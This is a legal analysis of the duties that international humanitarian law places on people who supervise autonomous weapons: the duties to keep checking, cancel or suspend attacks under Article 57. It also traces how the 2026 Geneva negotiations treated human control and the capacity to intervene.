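# Continuous oversight duties for human supervisors of autonomous weapons

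## Autonomous weapons, the people who supervise them, and the law that applies

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can find, choose and strike a target with no further human decision. Navies have had simple ones since about 1980. People still decide to use such a weapon, set its limits and activate it, and often someone watches it while it runs and has some means of stopping it. The law of armed conflict places duties on these people that continue after activation. While the weapon operates, they must check whether the attack is still lawful, stay attentive enough to notice if it is not, and keep a practical ability to halt it. Neglecting these duties can lead to civilian deaths, and in some circumstances it is a crime.

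### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have argued for years over how to define lethal autonomous weapon systems. They meet in Geneva in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 4 September 2026 the Group adopted a report by consensus. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reproduces paragraph 25 of the report, which describes such a system as at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

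The paragraph is not legally binding. France reminded the other delegations a day before adoption that the text was not a treaty, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session. In November the convention's review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, as Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). But the definition is close to the ones that armed forces and lawyers already use, and more governments have agreed on it than on any other.

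Decision-support systems, such as a program that recommends targets to a headquarters, fall outside the definition because they apply no force themselves and people decide what to do with their output. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that an earlier draft of the definition would not have covered such systems, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The definition also excludes a guided missile that flies to a target its crew picked out, and a weapon used against a specific group of targets. According to a United Nations transcript of a meeting shortly before adoption, the Group's Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that a specific group means one that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category, such as any tank that enters a valley, and the machine works out which objects belong to it,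 the weapon counts as autonomous.

The wording leaves unclear which components belong to a weapon, and a person supervising the weapon needs to know that. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" for these components. The Chair's view was that the new phrase, "operating together", has the same meaning, but Aurel Sari, the Exeter law professor who wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, thinks the change matters. A weather station may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording, but this is less certain under the new wording. In a network of sensors and launchers, the sensor that spots a target, the computer that confirms it and the launcher that fires may all differ from one strike to the next, and nobody can say in advance exactly what the weapon consists of.

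"Capable" is also a broad word. The Chair put on record that neither the purpose of the design nor the system's primary function matters, and that the Group had considered and not adopted proposals framed in those terms. A gun built to shoot down missiles would presumably count if it can also shoot down an aircraft with people aboard. The requirement of loss of life narrows the scope, but some national rules omit it. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, also covers non-lethal force (annotated text from CNAS, a Washington think tank, 2023). The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), was more satisfied than Sari with the July draft of the paragraph, calling it "workable and principled" and urging governments not to narrow it. The open questions make little difference in the ordinary case of a gun or missile system with a crew and a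 screen.

### From choosing every target to choosing none

A weapon that chooses its own targets may or may not have a person watching it. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini set out a five-level scale of human control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | The machine | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the attack | Selects the target and starts the attack |
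| 2 | Suggests possible targets | Chooses which of them to attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and engages targets | Watches, and can override a choice or abort the attack |
| 5 | Selects and engages targets according to goals fixed at planning or activation | Has no further part |

A level 3 weapon attacks only if its operator approves, so no attack takes place if the operator is distracted or doubtful. A supervised autonomous weapon is at level 4, where it attacks unless someone stops it, so the same distraction lets the attack go ahead. Most of the legal problems with supervision arise from this change in the effect of doing nothing.

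Paragraph 25 covers levels 4 and 5, because being able to intervene does not count as intervening. Level 3 is harder to classify. Human approval is surely an intervention, but the definition depends on what the weapon can do, so a weapon that can run at level 4 probably still meets the definition when its crew has set it to wait for approval.

The best-known weapon at level 4 is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships at close range. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. As Sari recounts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), the gun searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires and checks for a kill without operator input during the engagement. Amoroso and Tamburrini put it at level 4 together with Israel's Iron Dome, which launches interceptor missiles at incoming rockets. They would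 accept this light form of supervision for weapons that defend a site or vehicle with people in it, as an exception to a general rule that humans should choose the targets. The record of such weapons is a poor guide to future uses, because armed forces have so far used them mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians.

The Harpy works differently. It is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Its users can launch it without prior intelligence about where any target is. It listens for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives when it finds a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. This description comes from another piece by Sari, the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). When used this way, the Harpy belongs at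 level 5 because no human takes part between launch and impact.

The scale is rough. Level 4 means that somebody can stop the weapon, but it does not specify whether that person has two minutes or two seconds to act, or whether the screen shows enough information to make a judgement. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for two Dutch government advisory bodies, doubts that a power to override is very meaningful when the machine has chosen its target from millions of data points in a split second.

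### Operator, supervisor, commander

The operator activates the weapon or handles it directly. The supervisor's task is to watch it while it operates and to intervene if necessary. One soldier often does both jobs with a small launcher, but a ship or an air-defence unit may divide them. The commander has authority over both the operator and the supervisor, and either decides on the attack or answers for it.

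Before the weapon starts, people must choose the category of targets, build the profile that the weapon will compare with what it senses, and set how confident a match must be. Designers do part of this work long before any particular attack. The commander then decides whether to use the weapon, in what area, for how long and against what. Boutin adds that commanders are well placed to assess how reliable a system is, ask for its technical specifications and arrange for monitoring during use. The operator enters the settings and activates the weapon.

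Mobile rocket launchers, for example, are lawful targets, but nobody can settle in advance whether a particular object the sensors detect is one. As Sari puts it in the Lieber Institute piece, the object on the road may be an ice-cream van.

Suppose an air-defence battery is guarding an airfield, and its software classes an approaching aircraft as hostile. The supervisor notices that the aircraft is following an airline route at an airliner's speed, and has to decide whether to override, which means cancelling, suspending or redirecting the engagement. If there is time to call the commander, the commander may narrow the battery's settings or shut it down. Afterwards the operator and supervisor report what happened, and the commander decides whether the battery goes back into action and whether anyone's conduct needs investigation.

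Boutin thinks operators may have little real control, and that nobody can expect them "to meaningfully control or supervise complex data-driven systems". If she is right, much of the responsibility shifts to the commander who chose the weapon and organised its supervision, and to the engineers who designed the controls.

### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions, set out in Article 57 of the Protocol,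 requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets and spare civilians.

The United States, Israel and Turkey are among the states that have not joined the Protocol. Much of it still binds them as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of general state practice. Sari points out that this includes the duty to verify targets.

None of these rules bans autonomous weapons as such. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits how, when and where armed forces may use them, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future weapons. On that view, whether an attack is lawful depends heavily on what the weapon's human users do. Sari and the ICRC disagree about how much of a legal assessment a machine may carry out, but both hold that the obligations rest on people. Campaigners for a ban take the same position. In *Box V* (2026),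 a statement to the Geneva talks in March, Stop Killer Robots welcomed a line in the draft saying that nobody can transfer responsibility and accountability to machines.

The supervisor of an autonomous weapon owes the duty of oversight to the civilians within the weapon's reach, not to the weapon itself. A dam keeper similarly owes it to the people downstream to watch the water level. If the supervisor falls asleep at the console, civilians such as the passengers on an airliner could be harmed. The supervisor is accountable for this duty under military and international law, and the state that fields the weapon has its own obligations to other states.

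### What makes a crime

A breach of IHL is not automatically a crime. The state may be responsible for the breach, and Boutin notes that state responsibility can arise even without damage. Criminal law punishes individuals, and a prosecutor must prove more than the breach itself.

A gunner sees a bus full of civilians, aims at it and fires. The conduct is the aiming and firing. The result is the deaths, though for some crimes the attack alone is enough. Causation means that the passengers died because of the shot. The mental element is the state of mind that the crime requires, which may be intent, knowledge, recklessness (taking a serious risk while aware of it) or, for a few crimes, negligence. This gunner knew who was in the bus and meant to hit it.

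If an autonomous weapon selects the bus and a supervisor sees this on the screen but does not press the abort button, the same people die, but the case against the supervisor is much harder to make. The supervisor did not act, and criminal law does not generally treat a bystander as a killer for failing to rescue a stranger. Many legal systems make an exception, called commission by omission, for someone who had a legal duty to prevent the harm and was able to do so, such as a parent who lets a child starve. The prosecutor must therefore establish that the supervisor had such a duty, what it required at that moment, and that the abort button worked.

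To decide whether the supervisor's failure to press the stop button caused the passengers' deaths, the court has to work out what would have happened if the supervisor had pressed it. If the signal needed four seconds to reach the weapon and the missile hit after three, the passengers would have died anyway.

The mental element of a war crime may be the greatest difficulty. A gunner's aim is good evidence of what he wanted to hit, but a supervisor's inaction reveals much less. If the weapon destroys a bus, a supervisor who sat still looks much the same whether he wanted that result, trusted the weapon's target selection or had stopped paying attention. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that in some cases it may be impossible to find intent, knowledge or recklessness in anyone involved, so that no one is criminally liable for an attack that would have been a war crime if a person had chosen the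 target.

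## The duty to keep checking an attack and to stop it

The duty to keep watching an autonomous weapon comes mainly from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack. Diplomats agreed on its wording at a conference held from 1974 to 1977, and it does not mention autonomous weapons or their supervisors. Lawyers therefore have to infer from its general language what a supervisor must do to protect civilians after activating the weapon.

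### What Article 57 requires

The article's opening sentence requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects whenever they conduct military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that this sentence has legal force of its own, although many readers treat it as a preamble because it is so general. He points out that the paragraphs after it apply only to attacks, whereas this one applies to military operations, which include troop movements, manoeuvres and retreats. Its wider scope means that it must require something the other paragraphs do not.

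The International Law Association's study group, in *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare* (2017), also describes constant care as a positive and continuous obligation to reduce risk and prevent harm, which a party meets by exercising due diligence. The greater the danger to civilians, the more care the party owes. A crew supervising an air-defence gun beside an airport therefore owes more care than one supervising the same gun in mid-ocean.

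Article 57(2)(a) is more specific and binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from any attack likely to cause excessive civilian harm. For an autonomous weapon, these people are chiefly the commander and whoever sets the target profile. They do most of this work before the weapon is activated, but their duty can continue afterwards. Quéguiner notes that if time passes between the decision and the attack, the attacker has to update the information in case the target is no longer a military objective.

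Article 57(2)(b), the provision closest to a supervisor's job, requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause leaves open who must cancel or suspend the attack and whether anyone must actively look for these facts.

### Who must stop the attack

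Unlike Article 57(2)(a), Article 57(2)(b) does not name the people it binds. This could mean that the drafters intended to bind the same planners and commanders, or everyone in a position to cancel the attack. Quéguiner takes the wider view. He reports that the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol does too, applying the clause to planners but primarily to the people who carry out the attack. In modern warfare these are often different people, and a pilot may see something the planner could not.

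He takes examples of both from NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999. On 14 April, after a series of strikes on a convoy, NATO planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large columns. They suspended the operation for more than twenty minutes and sent in a slower aircraft to look. When its pilot reported a mixture of military and civilian vehicles, they called off all further attacks. Quéguiner thinks the planners acted properly once they had doubts, but could still be liable for not having had them before the first bombs fell. In the other case, disclosed at a NATO press briefing four days later, a pilot who had already launched a weapon at a radar site noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods, where it exploded harmlessly.

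That pilot's situation is the closest thing to a precedent for supervising an autonomous weapon. He learned something new while the weapon was on its way, and he could still divert it. But he knew exactly what it was about to hit, while a supervisor may find out only when the weapon selects a target.

A serious objection to binding people so far down the chain is that they may see only part of the plan. An army that wants to stop an enemy advance may need to destroy every bridge over a river, and it gains little unless it destroys them all. A tank driver looking at one bridge cannot tell whether the civilian harm there is excessive in relation to the whole plan. Some commentators conclude that only those who give the orders are criminally responsible in such a case. Quéguiner accepts the difficulty but rejects that conclusion. If the driver sees a crowd of fleeing civilians sheltering under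 the bridge, he cannot assume that the planners knew about them. He must at least hold his fire until they have left, or ask for confirmation of his orders.

A supervisor can do the same without knowing the wider plan, but must suspend the attack before asking, because an autonomous weapon may keep attacking in the meantime. Quéguiner's example of an aircrew supports this sequence. If the crew discover a red cross on what they had taken for a command post, they must suspend the attack, report the discovery and ask for confirmation. The attack stays suspended unless confirmation arrives.

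A soldier also cannot rely on having followed the plan. In Quéguiner's reading, instructions issued before an attack are never final, because the clause presupposes that someone may have made a mistake or new facts may emerge. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper dated December 2025, likewise holds that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own. The settings of an autonomous weapon are also advance instructions, so the same reasoning applies to them.

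### Whether the supervisor has to look

On a narrow reading of "becomes apparent", a supervisor who learns that the target is a bus must stop the attack, but does not have to check for buses. Some of Quéguiner's wording suggests this reading. He describes the duty as arising when soldiers "acquire, in the course of an operation, information that was not available" earlier, and the tank driver in his example has already seen the civilians under the bridge.

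The law requires supervisors to do more than react to what they see, since otherwise they could avoid the duty by switching off the screen. The clause belongs to an article that begins with constant care, and it is hard to take constant care of people without checking where they are. The study group also regards verification as a continuous obligation, and holds that an attacker must take into account both the civilian harm he knew about and the harm he should have known about from the available information. It cites the committee that reviewed the 1999 bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. According to that committee, commanders must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets during operations.

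The ICRC states that attackers must collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It also quotes the study group's objection that classifying whole groups of objects as military in advance "would negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target".

The better view is that Article 57(2)(b) contains the duty to stop an attack, while the duty to keep checking it comes from the obligations of constant care and verification. The verification clause may not cover a junior soldier at a console, because it binds only those who plan or decide on an attack. That soldier's duty to keep checking must then rest on constant care and on any orders the commander has given to meet the commander's own obligation. If those orders are vague, the commander bears much of the fault.

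What a prosecutor would have to prove about a supervisor's state of mind is quite different depending on which duty the supervisor broke. A supervisor who saw the bus and did nothing failed to stop the attack, while one who was asleep failed to keep checking it.

### What "feasible" excuses

The duty covers only feasible precautions. Under the usual definition, which appears in two protocols to the CCW, precautions are feasible if they are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, "including humanitarian and military considerations". When Britain signed Additional Protocol I, it offered a definition that mentioned the success of military operations but not civilians. Quéguiner observes that this seemed to let armies put their own interests first. Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified the protocol.

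The study group treats precautions as the rule and infeasibility as an exception that the attacker has to justify. Time, weather, terrain, enemy activity and a lack of equipment can all justify it. For example, only a commander with live drone video can keep gathering information up to the decision to attack and even during the attack. Danger to the attacker's own troops also counts, though it does not automatically outweigh danger to civilians.

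Whether money is a relevant circumstance is more contentious. The 2015 edition of the US Department of Defense's manual on the law of war listed it as one. The study group disagreed and preferred the view that a force must use equipment it already has in the field when doing so makes military sense and will reduce civilian harm. If the commander lacks the equipment or other means to establish that a target is military, "the attack must not take place".

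People who take every feasible precaution in good faith will still sometimes make mistakes. According to Quéguiner, the state is responsible for negligence but not for these mistakes. A supervisor who studies a blurred image and misjudges it has not necessarily broken any rule.

Speed raises the hardest question about feasibility for autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate told the Geneva talks in September 2026 that a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when threats reach an air-defence system within seconds. That seems right, and it might appear to follow that the faster the weapon, the less its users have to do.

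The ICRC disagrees, arguing that the use of an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If the attacker had another suitable weapon that allowed a person to intervene before the strike, the law may require its use. The ICRC also does not accept that a technical safeguard, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off after a set time, fulfils the duty by itself. On this reading, a legal assessment must consider what was feasible when the commander chose the weapon as well as what was feasible at the console. Singapore's example passes this test because no slower weapon would stop the missile, but the use of a fast autonomous weapon against trucks on a road might well fail it.

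The study group found no obligation to acquire the most precise or modern technology. It did find that a force must use a precision weapon it already has if doing so is feasible and will reduce civilian casualties, and it extended this reasoning to autonomous weapons. By the same logic, a force need not buy munitions that it can recall in flight, but if it already has them, it needs a reason to fire munitions it cannot recall instead.

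### When the attack begins and ends

Article 57(2)(b) applies to attacks, so when it applies depends on when there is an attack. Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", including defensive ones. A soldier's decision to fire a rifle comes moments before the violence, but the decision to use an autonomous weapon can come hours before it.

Suppose a crew activates several loitering munitions at noon to find and attack rocket launchers in a valley until four. At two, a column of refugees enters the valley. At three, one of the munitions dives on a vehicle.

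| How to define the attack | When the attack takes place | What the crew must do at two o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Activation alone is the attack | Noon | Nothing under 57(2)(b), because the attack is over |
| Each engagement is an attack and begins when the weapon selects a target | Around three | Nothing yet under 57(2)(b), though constant care applies |
| The whole mission is one attack | Noon to four | Cancel or suspend if the danger to the refugees makes the attack unlawful |
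| Each engagement is an attack and begins at activation (the ICRC's view) | Noon to three, for this strike | Cancel or suspend, as above, judging each possible strike separately |

The ICRC acknowledges that opinions differ but argues for activation as the starting point, because people have to make the legal assessment and cannot make it between an autonomous weapon's target selection and its strike. It also points to landmines, which resemble autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. A 1996 protocol to the CCW applies several of its rules from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

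The ICRC counts each engagement separately because of proportionality. If a four-hour mission were a single attack, a commander could weigh the civilian deaths from one strike against the military gains from twenty. The ICRC would let a commander consider strikes together only if they belong together, for example when several drones destroy radars as part of one assault on an air-defence system. Even then, the attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits.

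There is some tension in the ICRC's position, because if people can assess legality only before activation, the supervisor's purpose is not obvious. The reading that best fits the rest of the paper is that the assessment before activation authorises the strikes, and a later check can only withdraw that authorisation. Before activating the weapon, commanders must satisfy themselves that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. A commander who doubts this cannot activate the weapon and rely on the supervisor to catch the mistakes.

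The definition of an attack matters less than it appears from the table, because the duty of constant care covers the whole operation, including the parts when no attack is under way. But constant care is a general standard, and it is easier to hold someone to Article 57(2)(b), which requires a specific action at a specific moment. Only the definition that confines the attack to noon rules out any duty to cancel after activation, and that definition is hard to reconcile with the case of the pilot who diverted his weapon in flight.

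### States outside the Protocol

For states that never joined Additional Protocol I, such as the United States and Israel, the duty depends on customary law. *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts) explains that customary rules bind every state whatever treaties it has ratified, and that the rules that apply in civil wars also bind armed opposition groups. *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005) concluded that state practice has made constant care a binding norm in civil wars as well as wars between states. No state has made a reservation to Article 57(1), the protocol's provision on constant care. The chapter traces the idea of precautions to a 1907 convention on naval bombardment, which required commanders to see that an undefended town suffered as little harm as possible.

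The customary rules follow Article 57 closely. Rule 15 requires constant care, Rules 16 to 18 cover verification, the choice of weapons and the assessment of civilian harm, and Rule 19 contains the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. The wording differs in two ways. First, the verification rule binds "each party to the conflict" rather than those who plan or decide, so the party as a whole must keep checking and must organise its forces so that somebody does. Second, Rule 19 requires everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack, whereas the Protocol's cancellation clause omits the word "feasible". This omission can hardly matter in practice, since no reading of the Protocol obliges a soldier to do the impossible.

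The United States accepts at least part of this. Its State Department told Switzerland in 2009 that the Protocol's clause on choosing means and methods accurately stated a fundamental principle of the law of war. But the 2015 US manual described the standard as due regard or diligence rather than an absolute requirement to do everything possible, a description the study group found somewhat controversial. There is little doubt that American forces must take precautions, but it is less clear how much the United States thinks the duty requires.

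### Controlling effects, or judging before activation

In September 2026 the ICRC's delegate told the Geneva Group that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that the law does not necessarily demand "direct human control over a weapon system itself", according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate said this requirement follows from existing rules, under which users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. A crew could do much of that before the attack by choosing a small area, a short period and a type of target that civilians do not resemble.

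The ICRC's position paper adds that a weapon's design must let users monitor the circumstances and deactivate the weapon in time to cancel or suspend an attack when the law requires it. A weapon that does not allow this must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

It is not entirely clear how much of this is existing law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) derives the requirement to design weapons that can be stopped from the duty to cancel an attack, which is existing law. But it also lists supervision and deactivation, "to the maximum extent feasible", among rules for a future treaty. It acknowledges that states disagree about what the present rules require and that some of the protections it seeks would go beyond existing humanitarian law. The ICRC therefore has a stronger case for a duty to use an existing means of stopping an attack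 than for a duty to build one into the weapon.

Israel took the opposing view at the same session. Its delegate said that people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it, without continuous supervision. Israel argued that the text should concentrate on whether the outcome is lawful and leave the decision-making process to states. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) describes an older disagreement that underlies this one. Some people think the law is concerned only with effects, so armed forces may combine humans and machines however they like as long as the effects are lawful. Others think it also requires human evaluation and judgement. The ICRC's position draws on both views, since it is about effects but insists that people must control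 them.

Relying on a judgement made before activation means assuming that conditions at the time of the strike will be as the commander foresaw. That assumption is reasonable for a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea. The ICRC says that objects such as tanks, warships and military radars are less likely than others to lose their military character between activation and strike. The assumption is much weaker for a civilian truck that soldiers requisition in the morning and return in the afternoon. Norway's delegate, who argued for human control, accepted that a determination before activation is sometimes enough, but said that constant care requires reassessment when circumstances change.

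Israel also claims that the outcome is what counts, which is harder to reconcile with Article 57 because verifying, choosing and cancelling are all steps in a process. Quéguiner holds that bombing a target on the mere suspicion that it is military violates the law in itself, presumably even if the suspicion turns out to be correct.

A supporter of Israel's view could reply that the process need not be human. A machine that compares its target with a stored profile many times a second might be said to take more constant care than any soldier. The ICRC answers that the law places these duties on people, and that deciding whether something is a military objective takes judgement about context that no formula can fully capture. A more practical answer is that the machine can recheck only what its designers equipped it to recognise, and a profile for rocket launchers may contain nothing about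 refugees.

The ICRC also has to assume that users must be able to predict the weapon's effects well enough to limit them, and that "feasible" covers the choice of weapon. Its case for supervision depends on people at a screen being able to understand what they see and act in time, which is a factual question that cannot be answered by interpreting the treaty.

In the valley case, both sides would want a careful judgement at noon, but they differ over what the crew must do at two o'clock. If the crew can see the refugees and has a working link to the munitions, it has no good reason under Article 57 to leave the munitions running once a strike would be unlawful. If it can't see the valley and has no link, it can do nothing at two o'clock, and the question becomes whether the commander should have used munitions that nobody could recall.

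## What governments have agreed about continuous supervision

Governments have agreed that the use of autonomous weapons needs control and human judgement, but not that anyone must watch such a weapon while it runs or be able to stop it at every moment. The GGE argued about this in its final week, in September 2026, over a clause on keeping the capacity to act. Even the clause's supporters insisted they were not asking for constant supervision.

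Much of the evidence comes from unofficial United Nations transcripts of the meetings, produced by speech-recognition software. The software writes "laws" for LAWS, the abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems. In *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the Chair appears to say "controlling human judgment" when he must have said "control and human judgment". The transcripts are good evidence of what each delegation wanted, but weaker evidence of the exact words it proposed.

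### The drafts before September

From 2024 the Chair kept a "rolling text", a working draft that he revised as delegations commented. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), recorded only provisional agreement, on the understanding that no part was settled until the whole text was. Paragraph 6 of Box III, the third part of the text, began "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed". This judgement and control was meant to make the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law.

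Paragraph 7 listed ways for states to ensure this. They should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. The people responsible should be able to anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, and states should confine it to a defined perimeter and to military targets. States should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

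None of these measures requires a supervisor. The last comes closest, but "and/or" gives states a choice. In the earlier example of munitions circling over a valley until four o'clock, a self-destruct timer set for four would have satisfied that measure, even if nobody could recall the munitions when the refugees arrived at two. The paragraph also used "should", which made it a recommendation. But other parts of the text included requests for states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and to provide understandable interfaces. Those requests make most sense if somebody is watching a screen while the weapon operates.

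In January the Chair took the text to the convention's observers, who include campaign groups and states outside the treaty. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, found cautious optimism and some remaining concerns among the observers.

The Chair circulated a draft of the final report on 7 July. Paragraph 36 now covered the human role, paragraph 37 the factors that affect it, and paragraph 38 the list of measures. China quoted paragraph 36 in September as calling for "human judgment and control", without the words "context-appropriate". Turkey and Norway recalled that the paragraph also said this did not mean constant direct human control. The list of measures no longer included the defined perimeter, which Stop Killer Robots regretted. Human Rights Watch (2026) still urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and warned that anything less would undo the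 progress of twelve years of talks.

### Why the word order mattered

In August the Chair suggested changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 1 September, he did so because several delegations found it unclear to have "human" so close to "control". The suggested wording leaves open whether control has to be human.

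The United States welcomed the change. Its delegate said that the Group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that for decades weapons have contained automated control measures that give effect to human judgements. A timer that shuts a munition down would be one such measure. Israel had objected to the old phrase because it could suggest that people must keep controlling the system while it operates. The British delegate said that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls a force may need.

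Portugal worried that the new word order would allow control without any human in the loop. Pakistan's delegate argued that control is as human as judgement, because people set the boundaries of the area, limit the duration and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. The delegate added that attaching "human" only to judgement could suggest that a machine could control itself. Norway, which saw the old phrase as already a major concession, was very sceptical of the new order but willing to consider it if the text as a whole kept the essence of human control.

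The Chair had tried to compensate with a second sentence, proposing that human beings would exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with IHL. He presented the two changes as a package. The new version no longer contained the assurance about constant direct control, and Turkey asked for it to be restored.

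Some delegations thought the second sentence required too much, and others too little. Israel said it could require a human determination for each use, which in its view the law does not demand. The United States agreed that the rules on attacks require people to make some judgements in good faith, but said they do not require a specific finding that an attack is legal, which is not always practically possible. Norway objected that the sentence required too little, because it implied that a determination before activation would always be enough. Pakistan's delegate made a similar point about the word "provided", arguing that a state could decide in good faith that its weapon would behave lawfully, and that this decision would then replace control instead of being the reason for it.

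### The capacity to act on a judgement

Ireland proposed different wording that morning. It accepted the inverted phrase, restored the assurance about constant direct control, and allowed control to be direct or indirect. It added that, however people exercise control, they must retain the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects will be lawful in the circumstances of its use, and must "retain the capacity to give effect ...".

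The Irish delegate said the aim was to prevent one decision before activation from "standing in for human judgment indefinitely". He argued that the longer a weapon runs by itself, the wider the gap between the decision and the use of force. A day earlier, he had made the same argument about the definition of autonomous weapons, saying that an operator's assessment of a target degrades as the weapon operates over more space and time (United Nations transcript, 31 August). He also said that existing state practice meets the proposed standard.

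Singapore's delegate said that the clause seemed to impose constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be unworkable for air defence. Israel also had serious concerns. Finland's objection was the most precise. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, its delegate said that every weapon has a "point of no return", after which no person can abort the attack, and that the Irish wording could mean that an operator must be able to intervene even then. Finland wanted to delete "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate added that the weapon's own software could still abort the attack after people no longer could.

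Finland was right about the wording, because if "throughout" means at every moment, most weapons in flight could not satisfy the clause, including many that a soldier aims himself.

Norway replied that the clause did not mean this. It read the clause as saying that when the law requires people to make a judgement, they must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. Norway proposed its own wording, which referred to "different stages of the system's life cycle" and said that people must also have this capacity where changing circumstances require reassessment. The transcript has Norway saying "through the operation" where Ireland said "throughout", but this may be a software error, since Norway went on to defend "throughout".

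The reply deals with most of Singapore's example. If the law requires no new judgement in the few seconds between a missile's detection and its interception, the crew does not need a means of applying one. But governments would still have to agree on when the law does require a new judgement. In the valley, Norway would presumably say the refugees' arrival requires one. Israel, which wanted the text to list measures taken before use among the relevant factors, could answer that a good enough plan had already allowed for refugees.

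Pakistan's delegate said the two sides were closer than they sounded. The United States had itself suggested that people should give effect to their judgements, including through measures taken before the weapon is used. The remaining question was what giving effect to a judgement requires. If it requires only that personnel act with care and diligence, a diligent commander has met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing". Pakistan thought this was not enough. "Care is a standard of conduct and capacity is something different", the delegate said, using capacity to mean an ability to act.

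The distinction matters to a supervisor because a soldier can take care with any weapon, but can stop it only if somebody designed, bought and maintained the means. Suppose that the crew in the valley planned well, watched on a video feed as the refugees arrived, and had no way to recall the munitions. On the view that Pakistan rejected, the crew did everything the text required, and perhaps everyone else did too. On Pakistan's view, the failure came earlier, when the state fielded a weapon that nobody could stop or when the commander chose it for that valley. The capacity requirement would therefore fall mostly on governments and senior officers, which may be one reason some governments disliked it.

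Switzerland and Ecuador both said that a prior assessment is not enough. Switzerland argued that states must actually put the necessary technical and operational measures in place, but it did not ask for constant direct supervision. Australia regarded control and human judgement as a means of complying with the law, not a separate obligation, and could not support wording that required the listed measures in all circumstances. Sri Lanka went further than Ireland. It opposed the word "indirectly" as a loophole that would let machines attack without active real-time supervision. It was one of the few states to speak in favour of continuous oversight as such, but its delegate acknowledged the practical difficulties and welcomed attempts at a compromise.

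Late in the discussions, the United States also proposed a measure on supervision. It included "measures to the extent feasible to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", along with monitoring the weapon and intervening in its operation as necessary under the rules on attacks. The American delegate pointed out that the Group had already accepted in its 2019 report that intervention could be needed where feasible. The United States was willing to include monitoring and intervention in the text even though it had rejected human control as a legal standard more firmly than any other country.

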